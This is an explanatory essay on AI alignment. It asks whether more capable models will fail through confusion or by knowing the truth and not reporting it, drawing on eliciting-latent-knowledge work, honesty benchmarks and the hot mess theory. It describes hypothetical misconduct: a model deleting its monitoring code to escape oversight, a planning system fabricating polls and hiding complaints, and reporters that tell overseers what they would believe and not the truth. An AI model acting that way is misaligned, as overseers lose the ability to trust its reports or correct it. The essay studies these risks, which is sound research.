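# Will more capable AI models fail through confusion, or by knowing the truth and not reporting it?

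## Two ways a model can give a false answer

An AI model may give a false answer because it is mistaken about the world and nothing inside it corresponds to the truth. Or something inside it may track the truth while its answer says otherwise. An image-recognition program that finds no cow in a photograph of a cow on a beach has probably failed in the first way. A system that works out that someone has tampered with a security camera, but still reports that all is well, has failed in the second way. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, disagree about which failure will matter more as models become more capable. Some doubt that anyone can distinguish the two.

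### Spurious correlations

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The calculation contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Developers then feed the network examples, score each output with a number (the loss) that is high when the output is bad, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions, the outputs become good. Nobody writes the rule that the network ends up following, and quite different rules may fit the training examples equally well.

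Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. A person would have gone by shape. But the network could also classify the training pictures by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data showed which rule was intended.

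A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. The usual example is a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 pictures of camels, 950 of them on bare sand. A classifier that answers "cow" when there is grass and "camel" when there isn't gets 95% of each animal right. Developers normally check a classifier by testing it on pictures held back from training, but these come from the same source, so it will score about 95% on them too and the check won't reveal the problem. The classifier will still mislabel every cow photographed on a bare beach.

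The exceptions in the training set, fifty cows on bare ground and fifty camels on grass, raise the loss and so push the network to use something besides grass. How far it moves depends on the alternatives. If the animals are small and blurred, and a rule based on shape alone would be right only 90% of the time, then grass is the better single rule as measured by the training loss. If every cow stood on grass and no camel did, training would not push the network to use anything else.

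The cow on the beach is a real case, reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The researchers put photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". They also measured the effect on wildlife pictures from fixed automatic cameras, where the background hardly changes. Their classifier, trained on pictures from ten locations, got 19.06% of new pictures from those locations wrong and 41.04% of pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The scenery therefore accounted for much of the error, but even with most of the scenery removed, the error rate was more than twice as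 high at new locations. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations.

Spurious correlations can cause harmful errors in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system for detecting pneumonia that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Image classifiers have since improved, but they still make this kind of error. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) traces up to 15% of the best models' errors on manufactured objects, in a standard collection of labelled photographs, to spurious correlations. For example, a model answered "ski" for a picture that showed a ski mask and mountains but no skis.

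The same thing can happen to language models. Developers commonly train them on people's judgements of which answers are better, hoping they will learn to be helpful, harmless and honest. As *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* points out, a model may instead learn to choose by other features that happened to accompany the good answers. Length could easily be one such feature.

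If a classifier looks for cows by detecting only grass, its calculation is the same whether or not a beach has a cow on it. This is failure through confusion, because nothing in the model represents the fact it gets wrong. The natural remedy is a better classifier, or training on pictures of more cows in more places.

### A model that predicts the tampering

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, starts with a very different kind of model, one that predicts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. The camera watches a diamond in a vault. Suppose a thief fixes a photograph of the room in front of the lens and then takes the diamond. The camera still shows a diamond on its pedestal, as the model predicted. When someone asks the model whether the diamond is safe, it answers yes.

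One correct prediction of this kind proves little, because a model that always predicted a diamond would have got this case right too. But suppose the model is right across many cases. It predicts an empty pedestal when the thief leaves the camera alone, a diamond when the thief uses the photograph, and a picture with nobody in it when a guard walks up to the pedestal after the photograph has gone up. What the camera shows depends on the tampering, so, as Christiano and colleagues argue, a model could not get such predictions right unless some part of its calculation also depended on the tampering.

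Latent knowledge is information about the world that a model represents and uses, whether or not it states it. Latent knowledge that the model's answer omits or contradicts, for whatever reason, is unreported knowledge. The remedy for the cow classifier does not help the camera model, which already predicts very well and has what it needs to answer correctly. More training at prediction would not change its answer about the diamond.

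### Truthfulness and honesty

In *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans separates two standards that people ordinarily conflate when they talk about an AI system "telling the truth". A truthful system avoids saying false things, while an honest system asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If it instead says the Earth is round, in order to do better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest.

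Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put this into mathematics. Let $Y$ be the thing in question, say the state of the sky, and let $y$ be the model's answer. The answer is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if no other answer $y'$ is more probable by the model's own lights, given what the model observes, $o$:

$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y = y' \mid o)$$

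The subscript $A$ means that the probabilities are the model's own. A model that gives sunshine a 70% chance and cloud 30% is honest when it answers "sunny", even if the day turns out cloudy. A system with incomplete knowledge can always be honest, though truthfulness may be too much to require of it.

The two standards converge as a model's knowledge improves. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments and with enough information, there is a level of capability above which a model's honest answers are exactly the true ones. Their proof does not show that a capable model will be honest.

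*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately, using 1,500 examples, each built around a factual statement. The researchers asked a language model about the statement three times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. (For yes-or-no statements, they added two indirect questions as a check.) They also gave the model a task that pressured it to assert something false, such as writing text that might mislead an audience. Accuracy measures whether the belief matches the facts, and honesty measures whether the model contradicts its belief under pressure. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, the researchers recorded "no belief" and did not count a lie. They also did not count evasive replies as lies. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but not more honest, which is hard to explain if accuracy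 and honesty are one quality.

Ren and colleagues tested only for explicit falsehoods and left out cases where a model keeps quiet. Evans would not call silence dishonest either, and treats a system's willingness to answer as well as it can as a separate virtue, candour. Unreported knowledge is a broader category than dishonesty because it includes silence. A model that describes the footage accurately but doesn't mention the photograph in front of the lens has asserted nothing false, yet the owner of the diamond is no better off than if it had lied.

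### When a model "knows"

All of this leans heavily on the word "know". Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of it. What they offer is a list of signs that, taken together, strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. Three of them do most of the work:

- The question is unambiguous and concerns something out in the world, and the better answer is very different from the one the model gave.
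- Some feature of the model's internal calculation tracks the thing in question, and does so robustly.
- That feature plays a causal part in the model's good performance, including its performance on the very input at issue.

They add that the model must understand how people talk about the subject, which rules out wrong answers caused by misunderstanding the question. They do not claim that every case of knowledge must show all these signs, and they leave the final decision to human judgement. They think this is good enough for now because the known failures are flagrant.

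The camera model shows all of them. "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?" is a plain question with clearly different yes and no answers. Something in the model changes depending on whether the photograph covers the lens. If a researcher could disable it, the model's predictions for covered cameras would go wrong.

The grass classifier meets only the clarity criterion. The question "Is there a cow in this picture?" is clear, but the only internal feature that might track cows is the grass detector, and it stops tracking them when they aren't on grass. The grass detector explains both the model's high score in training and its failure on beach pictures.

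Suppose a messier network also registers the animal's outline somewhere in its calculation but doesn't use it to produce its final answer. A researcher could detect the outline with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activations (the intermediate numbers in its calculation). But the outline contributes nothing to the network's performance, so the third sign is missing. By the Alignment Research Center's standard, a successful probe is therefore not enough to show that a model knew something. Real networks may well contain a lot of unused information like this. Whether networks have beliefs at all is also disputed.

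### Misalignment and mistakes

Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction in its plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, such as by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny but that the system knows are wrong. It uses "mistake" for cases where the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

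Shah and colleagues expect mistakes and misalignment to need different solutions. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so making systems more capable is a large part of the solution, and ordinary safety engineering can deal with much of the rest. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the main body of their plan.

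*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, gives an example of why the distinction matters. A company catches its model deleting the code that monitors the model's actions. The deletion would look the same whether the model was confused and trying to speed up a slow program, or was trying to escape monitoring. If it was confused, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

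DeepMind, however, uses "know" very broadly. Under its precise definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse, meaning reasons present in the system itself or in its training. A reason can qualify even if the system could never put it into words, as long as a probe could find it. A loan-scoring program with a learned bias against a minority group is therefore misaligned. If a system jokes about death to someone without knowing that the person is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. The grass classifier's reliance on grass could also count as misalignment if it caused harm, even though the classifier would not count as knowing there was a cow under the Alignment Research Center's tests. The two standards therefore classify some failures differently, and a figure for how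 many failures are "misalignment" depends on which one the person counting uses.

### Three conditions behind one false answer

Return to the camera and the false answer that the diamond is safe. At least three different conditions could produce it.

The model may not know about the photograph, which would be failure through confusion, as with the cow. Perhaps its training included no case of somebody covering a lens, and nothing in its computation represents the photograph. It should then also do badly at predictions involving covered cameras in general.

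The model may instead know the truth but have no reason to report it. Suppose its overseers, the people or systems that judge its outputs, trained it to answer questions by rewarding the answers they judged correct. They could do this only for cases they understood, and suppose they judged all of those correctly. Then "say what is true" and "say what a person watching the footage would conclude" earned the same reward. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* observes that such a model has no reason to prefer one to the other. It might settle on either without any wish to deceive.

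This failure resembles the grass problem. Throughout training, what a person would conclude matched the truth, as grass appeared with cows, but the two can differ when the person can no longer see what is going on. Here, though, the model already has the information missing from its answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen even if all the feedback in training is correct. If the evaluator would go wrong anywhere outside the training cases, a training method that does not favour one equally capable model over another may produce one that says what the evaluator would believe. The theorem concerns what training can guarantee and does not show how often the bad outcome occurs.

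Finally, a model may conceal what it knows in order to bring about a result. This is strategic concealment, a special case of unreported knowledge. Shah and colleagues imagine a city-planning system that has settled on one layout for every neighbourhood. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, so it fabricates polls in the plan's favour and hides the complaints. Such a system has a reason to defeat any check its overseers introduce. A model that has only learned to echo human opinion has no such reason, and better questions or a better training set might bring out what it knows.

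Researchers disagree about which of these conditions will cause more capable models to fail. Many alignment researchers argue that failure through confusion shrinks as models improve, and that the main danger then is that a model knows something and does not report it, whether or not it has a purpose in withholding it. Others expect even very capable models to keep failing mostly through error and inconsistency, and they point out that investigations of alarming behaviour have often found an innocent explanation. A third position is that no one can cleanly separate the two kinds of failure, since a network may have one circuit that drives a behaviour and another that registers the behaviour as wrong, and it is unclear what "the model" knew in that case.

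## The case that the main danger is knowledge a model does not report

People who worry about unreported knowledge mostly agree with their critics that a very capable AI system will understand what people say and mean, and a good deal about the world that people do not. They worry that it could understand all this and still not act on what people meant, or not tell them what it knows.

### A genie that understands the wish

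In an older form of the argument, in circulation by 2013, someone summons a superintelligent machine like a genie, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and gets a disaster. Because the machine is superintelligent, it could understand the wish and grant it, and nobody built it to be cruel. The remaining explanation is that it understood exactly what the person meant, but its goals gave it no reason to act accordingly.

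Critics think such stories are confused. In a public debate on AI risk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed an imaginary AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. As *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* recounts, Mitchell objected that a machine smarter than people in every respect would surely understand the reason for the request. The name for the supposed fallacy seems to come from Richard Loosemore, who was using it by 2012. Loosemore also argued that a machine confused enough to mistake a permanent dopamine drip for human happiness would be too confused about everything else to become powerful.

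The usual reply is that knowledge and goals are different things. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* uses the dopamine example to set out the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In his view, a system with the goal of making humans happy would understand the protests and know that its programmers now thought the goal was a mistake. It would carry on anyway, because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers wanted.

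The programmers couldn't rely on telling the system to do what they mean, because they would have to build in that instruction at the start, when the system is still too simple to understand it. The finished system could explain exactly how they should have written the instruction, but by then it would be too late.

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* accepts that knowledge is not the same as goals, but questions the point about timing. Neural networks improve fairly gradually, so developers can pause training when a model already understands human values fairly well but is not yet dangerous, and use that understanding to set its goals. Training on human feedback already works a little like this. A limited number of human judgements is enough to pick out a complicated pattern of behaviour, because the model already represents most of what it needs.

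This is a real concession to Mitchell, and it changes the developers' problem from defining "happy" to getting training to pick out the right thing from everything the model understands. "What people want" is very close to "what people will approve of", so training could pick out the wrong one.

### Benign and malign failures

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, makes a related distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it meets a situation it can't handle. In a malign failure, it remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. For example, a delivery robot that stops in the snow has failed benignly, while one that keeps its record clean by hiding the parcels it has broken has failed malignly. Benign failures can still kill people, but they don't consistently push events in any one direction.

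The same idea is behind Christiano's definition of alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described an AI as intent aligned if it "is trying to do what you want it to do". Such an AI can still make mistakes, even catastrophic ones, but he counts those as a separate problem of competence.

The word "trying" is hard to define. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise" and says it is unclear how to apply a notion like motive to an AI system. A system is not necessarily trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced successfully, but people are not all trying to have as many descendants as possible. Christiano thinks "what you want" is even harder to define.

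The problem of eliciting latent knowledge avoids much of this because it concerns a matter of fact, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody has to decide what the AI is trying to do, or whether it is "lying", to ask that question. Christiano came to this problem through a more worrying one, in which training produces a competent system with aims of its own. The vault example isolates a difficulty that would exist even without such aims.

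### The argument step by step

In its modern form the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Confusion raises the training loss, so training tends to remove it.
2. A sufficiently capable model comes to know things that its overseers cannot check.
3. Overseers reward the answers that look right to them.
4. The failures that remain therefore gather where the model knows better than it says.

Whether training removes confusion is an empirical question. It might not in the case of the cow classifier, because relying on grass raises the loss only if the training pictures include some cows without grass. The closest thing to a general proof that training removes confusion is a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, on which Friedl and colleagues build. Roughly, the theorem is that a system which makes nearly the best possible choices however its circumstances change must have learned a nearly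 correct model of what causes what. A classifier that relies on grass does not meet this condition, because it would do badly if the cows were moved to a beach. But the theorem assumes excellent performance under every change, and does not show that training on real data produces such a system.

Whether models come to know things their overseers cannot check is also an empirical question. Friedl and colleagues describe two ways it could happen. One party may have more information than the other. For example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but in 1846 Johann Galle had a telescope good enough to see it. Or both parties may have the same information, but only one can use it. A drone might stream its laser-scanner readings to a human operator who sees only a cloud of points, while the drone has a good idea of the shapes and distances of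 nearby objects.

At the end of 2025, much of this was still a forecast. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, says the models of that time were well within the range where people could understand what a model was doing by reviewing its work, though they sometimes needed help with long records. It also says that models already fail to reveal important facts about their goals and latent knowledge in many situations, and predicts that this will get worse as their behaviour becomes harder to evaluate.

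The claim about rewards is different because it mostly describes how training on human judgement works. An overseer who can't observe a fact can't reward a model for reporting it correctly. When there is another check, such as running a program to see whether it works, the reward can follow the truth more closely. The argument is about questions with no such check, and how many important questions lack one is again an empirical matter.

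The conclusion is about the share of failures that involve unreported knowledge, and that share could rise without the danger growing. Suppose a model makes 100 serious errors, 90 through confusion and 10 in which it knew better. If a more capable successor makes 9 errors through confusion and still makes 10 in which it knew better, unreported knowledge now accounts for more than half the errors, although the number of such errors hasn't changed. To show that the danger grows, one would also have to show that models leave more of what they know unreported as they become more capable, or that what they leave out matters more.

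The reasoning also has a gap. A model that learns to answer honestly on questions people can check might keep doing so on questions they can't. It could then know far more than its overseers without endangering them, because it would tell them what it knows. Most of the work by Christiano and colleagues is about whether developers can count on this.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

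Christiano and colleagues describe a vault, the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that an AI can combine in complicated ways to stop thieves. The core of the AI is the predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show. People judge whether the outcome in predicted footage is good, and the developers train another model to imitate those judgements. They then search through many sequences of actions and carry out the one whose predicted footage scores best.

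This design is attractive because people can approve a plan's result without understanding how the plan works. But this also means they can't distinguish, by the result alone, a plan that catches the thief from one that puts a photograph in front of the camera, since both end with a picture of a diamond on a pedestal. If the photograph is easier to arrange, the search may well select that plan.

Christiano and colleagues recommend more cameras and more careful judges but don't want to depend on them, since a sufficiently clever plan might defeat every sensor at once. They would prefer to ask the AI whether the footage shows what is really in the room. If it answered "no", people could reject the plan even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

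For this they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions in words. This arrangement is not unusual. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a chess network with one output rewarded when white wins and another when black wins. Both outputs draw on everything the network has learned about chess.

The developers then have to train the reporter using only questions they know the answers to. So they let a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and when it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough that they notice. They hope that a reporter that gets these cases right will also get the difficult ones right later, when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

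### Two reporters with the same score

At least two different reporters would do well in this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Given some evidence, one can calculate the probability of each value of each variable. Real minds and neural networks are messier, but with this simplification one can say exactly what a reporter does.

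The human's network might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator finds the points that contain diamond and reports whichever of the human's descriptions fits them. This is the answer the human *should* believe, given what the predictor has inferred.

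A human simulator ignores nearly all of this. It takes the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports the conclusion. It gives the answer that the human *would* believe. Here are the two reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?":

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Could be in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
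| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | No | Yes | Not with a correct label |

The reporters differ only in the last case, and people watching the footage can't correctly label that case.

Human mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the developers collect a million labels and 0.1% of them are wrong because the watcher was fooled. The direct translator gives the true answer each time, so training penalises it 1,000 times. The human simulator predicts that the watcher will be fooled and gives the same wrong answer as the label, so it is never penalised. If each mismatch adds 1 to the total loss, the direct translator has an average loss of 0.001 and the human simulator has a loss of 0, so training favours the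 human simulator. As Astral Codex Ten observes, even one wrong label is enough to break the tie between them.

This assumes that the mistakes are predictable. If 400 of the 1,000 wrong labels were slips of the finger, the human simulator would get those wrong too, and its advantage would fall from 1,000 labels to 600. If all the errors were random, it would have no advantage.

Christiano and colleagues think developers can probably deal with label errors. For example, a learning method that needed only 10,000 examples to find the direct translator could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Developers could penalise only answers that are clearly worse than some alternative, train another AI to point out how a label might be wrong, and recheck the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. They think it might even be possible to collect a billion labels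 without any errors.

But perfect labels only ensure that the competing rules fit the data equally well. Which rule the model learns then depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some rules over others. For example, a method may tend to find simpler rules first.

### Trying to break the tie

A preference for simplicity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has already worked out. For a small predictor, the direct translator could easily be simpler.

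As predictors become more capable, translating their concepts into human ones may take more work, while simulating a human stays equally complex. Suppose one predictor represents solid objects, a later one represents molecules and a still later one represents atoms. Each step takes the predictor's concepts further from "diamond" and "room". At some point the human simulator may become the simpler reporter, and a preference for simplicity will then favour it. This part of the case links the danger most directly to capability, but it depends on better models using concepts that are harder to translate. Christiano and colleagues say they don't know whether better models will do so.

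A preference for speed has a similar weakness. Suppose a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, the watcher is certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft itself is not yet certain. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can stop calculating at that point and answer "safe". "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes speed as more promising than simplicity, because the direct translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already done. It leaves open the possibility that honesty would be the faster policy for some set of training questions.

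Better training data might also separate a reporter that reports what the model knows from one that simulates a human watcher. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. An operator exploits one and labels the result truthfully. A watcher who happens to check only a few of the others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this watcher will contradict the label, so training will penalise it.

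However, a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred, and it would then match the operator's labels every time. It would fail only on an attack that no person could have thought of, perhaps one that uses an unknown quirk of transistors, so no human operator could supply examples of it for training. Giving the operator AI assistants lets the training data include more sophisticated tricks, but the same problem returns if the strong AI understands something that even a person with assistants does not.

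Christiano and colleagues work through these ideas as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another looks for any conceivable case, however unlikely, where it would fail. The game can therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50%.

### Why nobody has to intend a deception

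A human simulator answers every question with what a person would conclude, whether or not that conclusion is true, and it does this without any intent to mislead. The predictor isn't hiding anything either, because it only predicts footage.

The system as a whole can still deceive its developers, even if no part of it represents that goal. If a human simulator approves the plans, every plan that would fool a person passes, and nothing steers the search away from such plans. The search might find one by trying actions more or less at random. The developers would then have a machine that covers its own camera and reports that all is well.

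Astral Codex Ten gives an example from language models. Asked what happens when you break a mirror, an early model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. In a hypothetical follow-up, someone asks the advanced model whether this is true, and it would probably say that it is only a superstition. The advanced model gives the worse answer because it is better at predicting what people would write, which is what its training rewarded. Training it to avoid superstitions would correct the answer about mirrors, but might only teach it to give answers that its trainers would accept.

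Evidence that a model has no secret plans therefore doesn't dispose of the worry about unreported knowledge.

### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for a system's decisions and diamonds for its reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it decides.

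The main example is an AI that is given a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then asked whether the sun was shining. The report doesn't say, but sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI can make a good guess. The developers have only the same reports, so they can't check whether the answer is true, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward. The missing arrow formally represents the claim that overseers can reward only what looks right to them.

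The circumstances can also change. The reports may start to come from a hotter country, where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C, or the wind gauge may jam and show no wind every day. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it makes the best possible choice under every such change. If such a system's reward depends on the actual weather and it learns that the gauge has jammed, it will stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from everything else.

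Their positive result, that a capable enough system's honest answers are the true ones, needs two conditions. The observations must settle the question, so that someone with a perfect model of the world would be certain of the answer. The system must also be capable enough. Let $\delta$ be its regret, the expected reward it loses by not making the best possible choices. If $o$ is what the system observes and $y^*$ is the true answer, its own probability for the truth satisfies

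$$\Pr_A(Y = y^* \mid o) \ge 1 - C\delta$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the environment. Once $\delta$ is below $1/(2C)$, the system gives the truth a probability above one half. The truth is then its best guess.

An example from football shows why both conditions matter. A referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake, because the information they give doesn't settle the matter. Another referee has perfect linesmen but mistakenly believes they took bribes. This referee also makes honest mistakes, but only a better understanding of the situation would prevent them, because the information is already perfect.

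The negative results add an evaluator, which judges the answers by its own best guess at the truth. In the first result, the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning that the system's best guess at the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess at the truth. Every robustly capable system then gives the answers that the evaluator believes, as in the example of the thousand wrong labels.

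The impossibility theorem is about an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. During training, a system that always says what the evaluator believes also always says what is true, so a training method that selects only for capability cannot rule it out. Outside training, the system repeats the evaluator's mistakes. For instance, an engineer who labels simple programs accurately may end up with a model that calls a program correct whenever its bug is too subtle for the engineer to spot.

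So no training method that uses only behaviour, and is indifferent in this way, is certain to produce an honest system. This is a weaker result than "impossibility" may suggest, because it depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either system. Real learning methods do favour some systems over others, and the theorem would not apply to a method that developers could show favours honesty. Nor does it apply to methods that use the model's internals. Christiano and colleagues had already pointed out the tie, and the theorem shows that it doesn't depend on the details of the vault.

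Its other assumptions mostly favour the developers. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only for lack of information. The system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so there is no problem of translating a description of atoms into one of diamonds. Even with these advantages, the developers are not guaranteed an honest system.

The positive result is more fragile. Like the result about learnable mistakes, it requires that the right choice depend on the state of the world and that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward. These conditions hold for the weather reporter but not for an AI whose answers decide what a vault will do next.

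Economists have ways of getting people to reveal what they privately know, but Friedl and colleagues explain why these don't solve the problem for AI models. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you, because the winner actually gets the object. A deployed model usually gets nothing for an honest answer, so its training has to have made it honest even when honesty brings no reward.

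### Two reasons to expect things to work out

Christiano and colleagues find that people who are optimistic about alignment in practice tend to hold one of two views. The first is that honesty will be easy to achieve, either because a model trained to answer the questions people can check will also answer the others honestly, or because some other method will work well enough. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question.

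They would prefer not to rely on it. The two reporters give different answers only where people can't tell which is right, so a good record on checkable questions is weak evidence about the rest. Researchers can look for better evidence by, for example, withholding answers they know or trying to read a model's knowledge from its activations. The authors think theory can help by identifying what such experiments should measure. If they had to deploy a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering. A reporter that goes wrong outside its training will probably give the answer a person would have given, so an unexpected alarm from even one reporter deserves attention.

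The other view is that the problem is real but can wait, because it may arise only with AI far more capable than people. Until then, developers can rely on weaker systems, break hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to check, and use those systems to help solve the problem before it becomes urgent. Christiano and colleagues reply that there may not be much time. A method that depends on AI being unable to outwit people could stop working soon after AI reaches human level, perhaps with little warning. They also think developers will be better at handing the research over to AI if they have already made some progress themselves.

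*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports the plan of handing the research over to AI, but notes that the AI must itself be trustworthy. Making it trustworthy may require solving some of the problems it was supposed to solve. If the AI knows of a flaw in its own proposal that its overseers can't see, they still have to hope it will tell them.

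## The case that capable models will go on failing through error and inconsistency

The argument that capable models will know the truth and not report it begins with the claim that training removes confusion. Some people expect confusion to persist, for two reasons. Better models get harder work, on which they make new mistakes. Intelligence itself may also make behaviour less orderly, in which case very capable systems will often make scattered errors that serve no purpose.

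### The hot mess theory

The idea that intelligence brings disorder comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google. The essay starts from a familiar story in which the owner of a paperclip company tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine overthrows governments and covers the Earth with factories. The machine must be extremely single-minded as well as clever to do this, and Sohl-Dickstein doubted that the two go together. Humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they hold conflicting goals, keep changing them and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, they usually do something ill-conceived, and are rarely following some other clear goal. A small change in the wording of the request might have led them to do something else.

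Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence and tested it with a survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-wrote, describes the method. Four people compiled a list of 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, partly by judging how far each entity acts as if it were pursuing one fixed goal. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters what the theory predicted. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

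The survey had only eleven raters, who were acquaintances of Sohl-Dickstein with similar scientific training, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot in the essay. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question about coherence differently.

They may also have been rating simplicity. An ant does few things, and one short description covers nearly all of them. A person does thousands of things in many settings, and an observer who can't see what connects them may call the person incoherent. The essay acknowledges that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand fewer of the things crows do.

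The result for organisations could be due to how they got onto the list. If organisations become well known by being either very clever or very focused, those that are neither never make the list. The less clever organisations on the list will then mostly be focused, even if cleverness and focus are unrelated among organisations in general.

Even if the theory is true, a less coherent system may be better at achieving its goals. Sohl-Dickstein suggests thinking of effective ability as total ability multiplied by the fraction the system applies coherently. A system with 100 units of ability that applies half of them coherently has an effective ability of 50, while one with 1,000 units that applies a fifth of them has an effective ability of 200.

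### Harder work for better models

The argument from harder work needs no theory of intelligence. People don't use a better model only for the jobs its predecessor could do.

If a task consists of 100 steps that must all go right, a model that gets one step in 100 wrong will complete it about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). A successor that gets one step in 1,000 wrong will complete the same task about 90% of the time. But if users then give the successor tasks of 1,000 steps, its success rate falls back to about 37%, even though its error rate per step is a tenth of the earlier model's.

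This argument assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. A model will fail less often if it notices and fixes its mistakes, or if its users give it only tasks it can nearly always finish. But people have a strong incentive to try a new model on tasks its predecessor couldn't do, so errors could persist at any level of capability.

The argument concerns the number of failures and does not show that most will come from confusion. Harder tasks are often harder to check, and Christiano and colleagues expect unreported knowledge to become a problem where people can't check the answers. Longer and harder work could therefore produce more of both kinds of failure. Finding out which kind is more common requires examining the failures themselves.

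### Consistent and scattered errors

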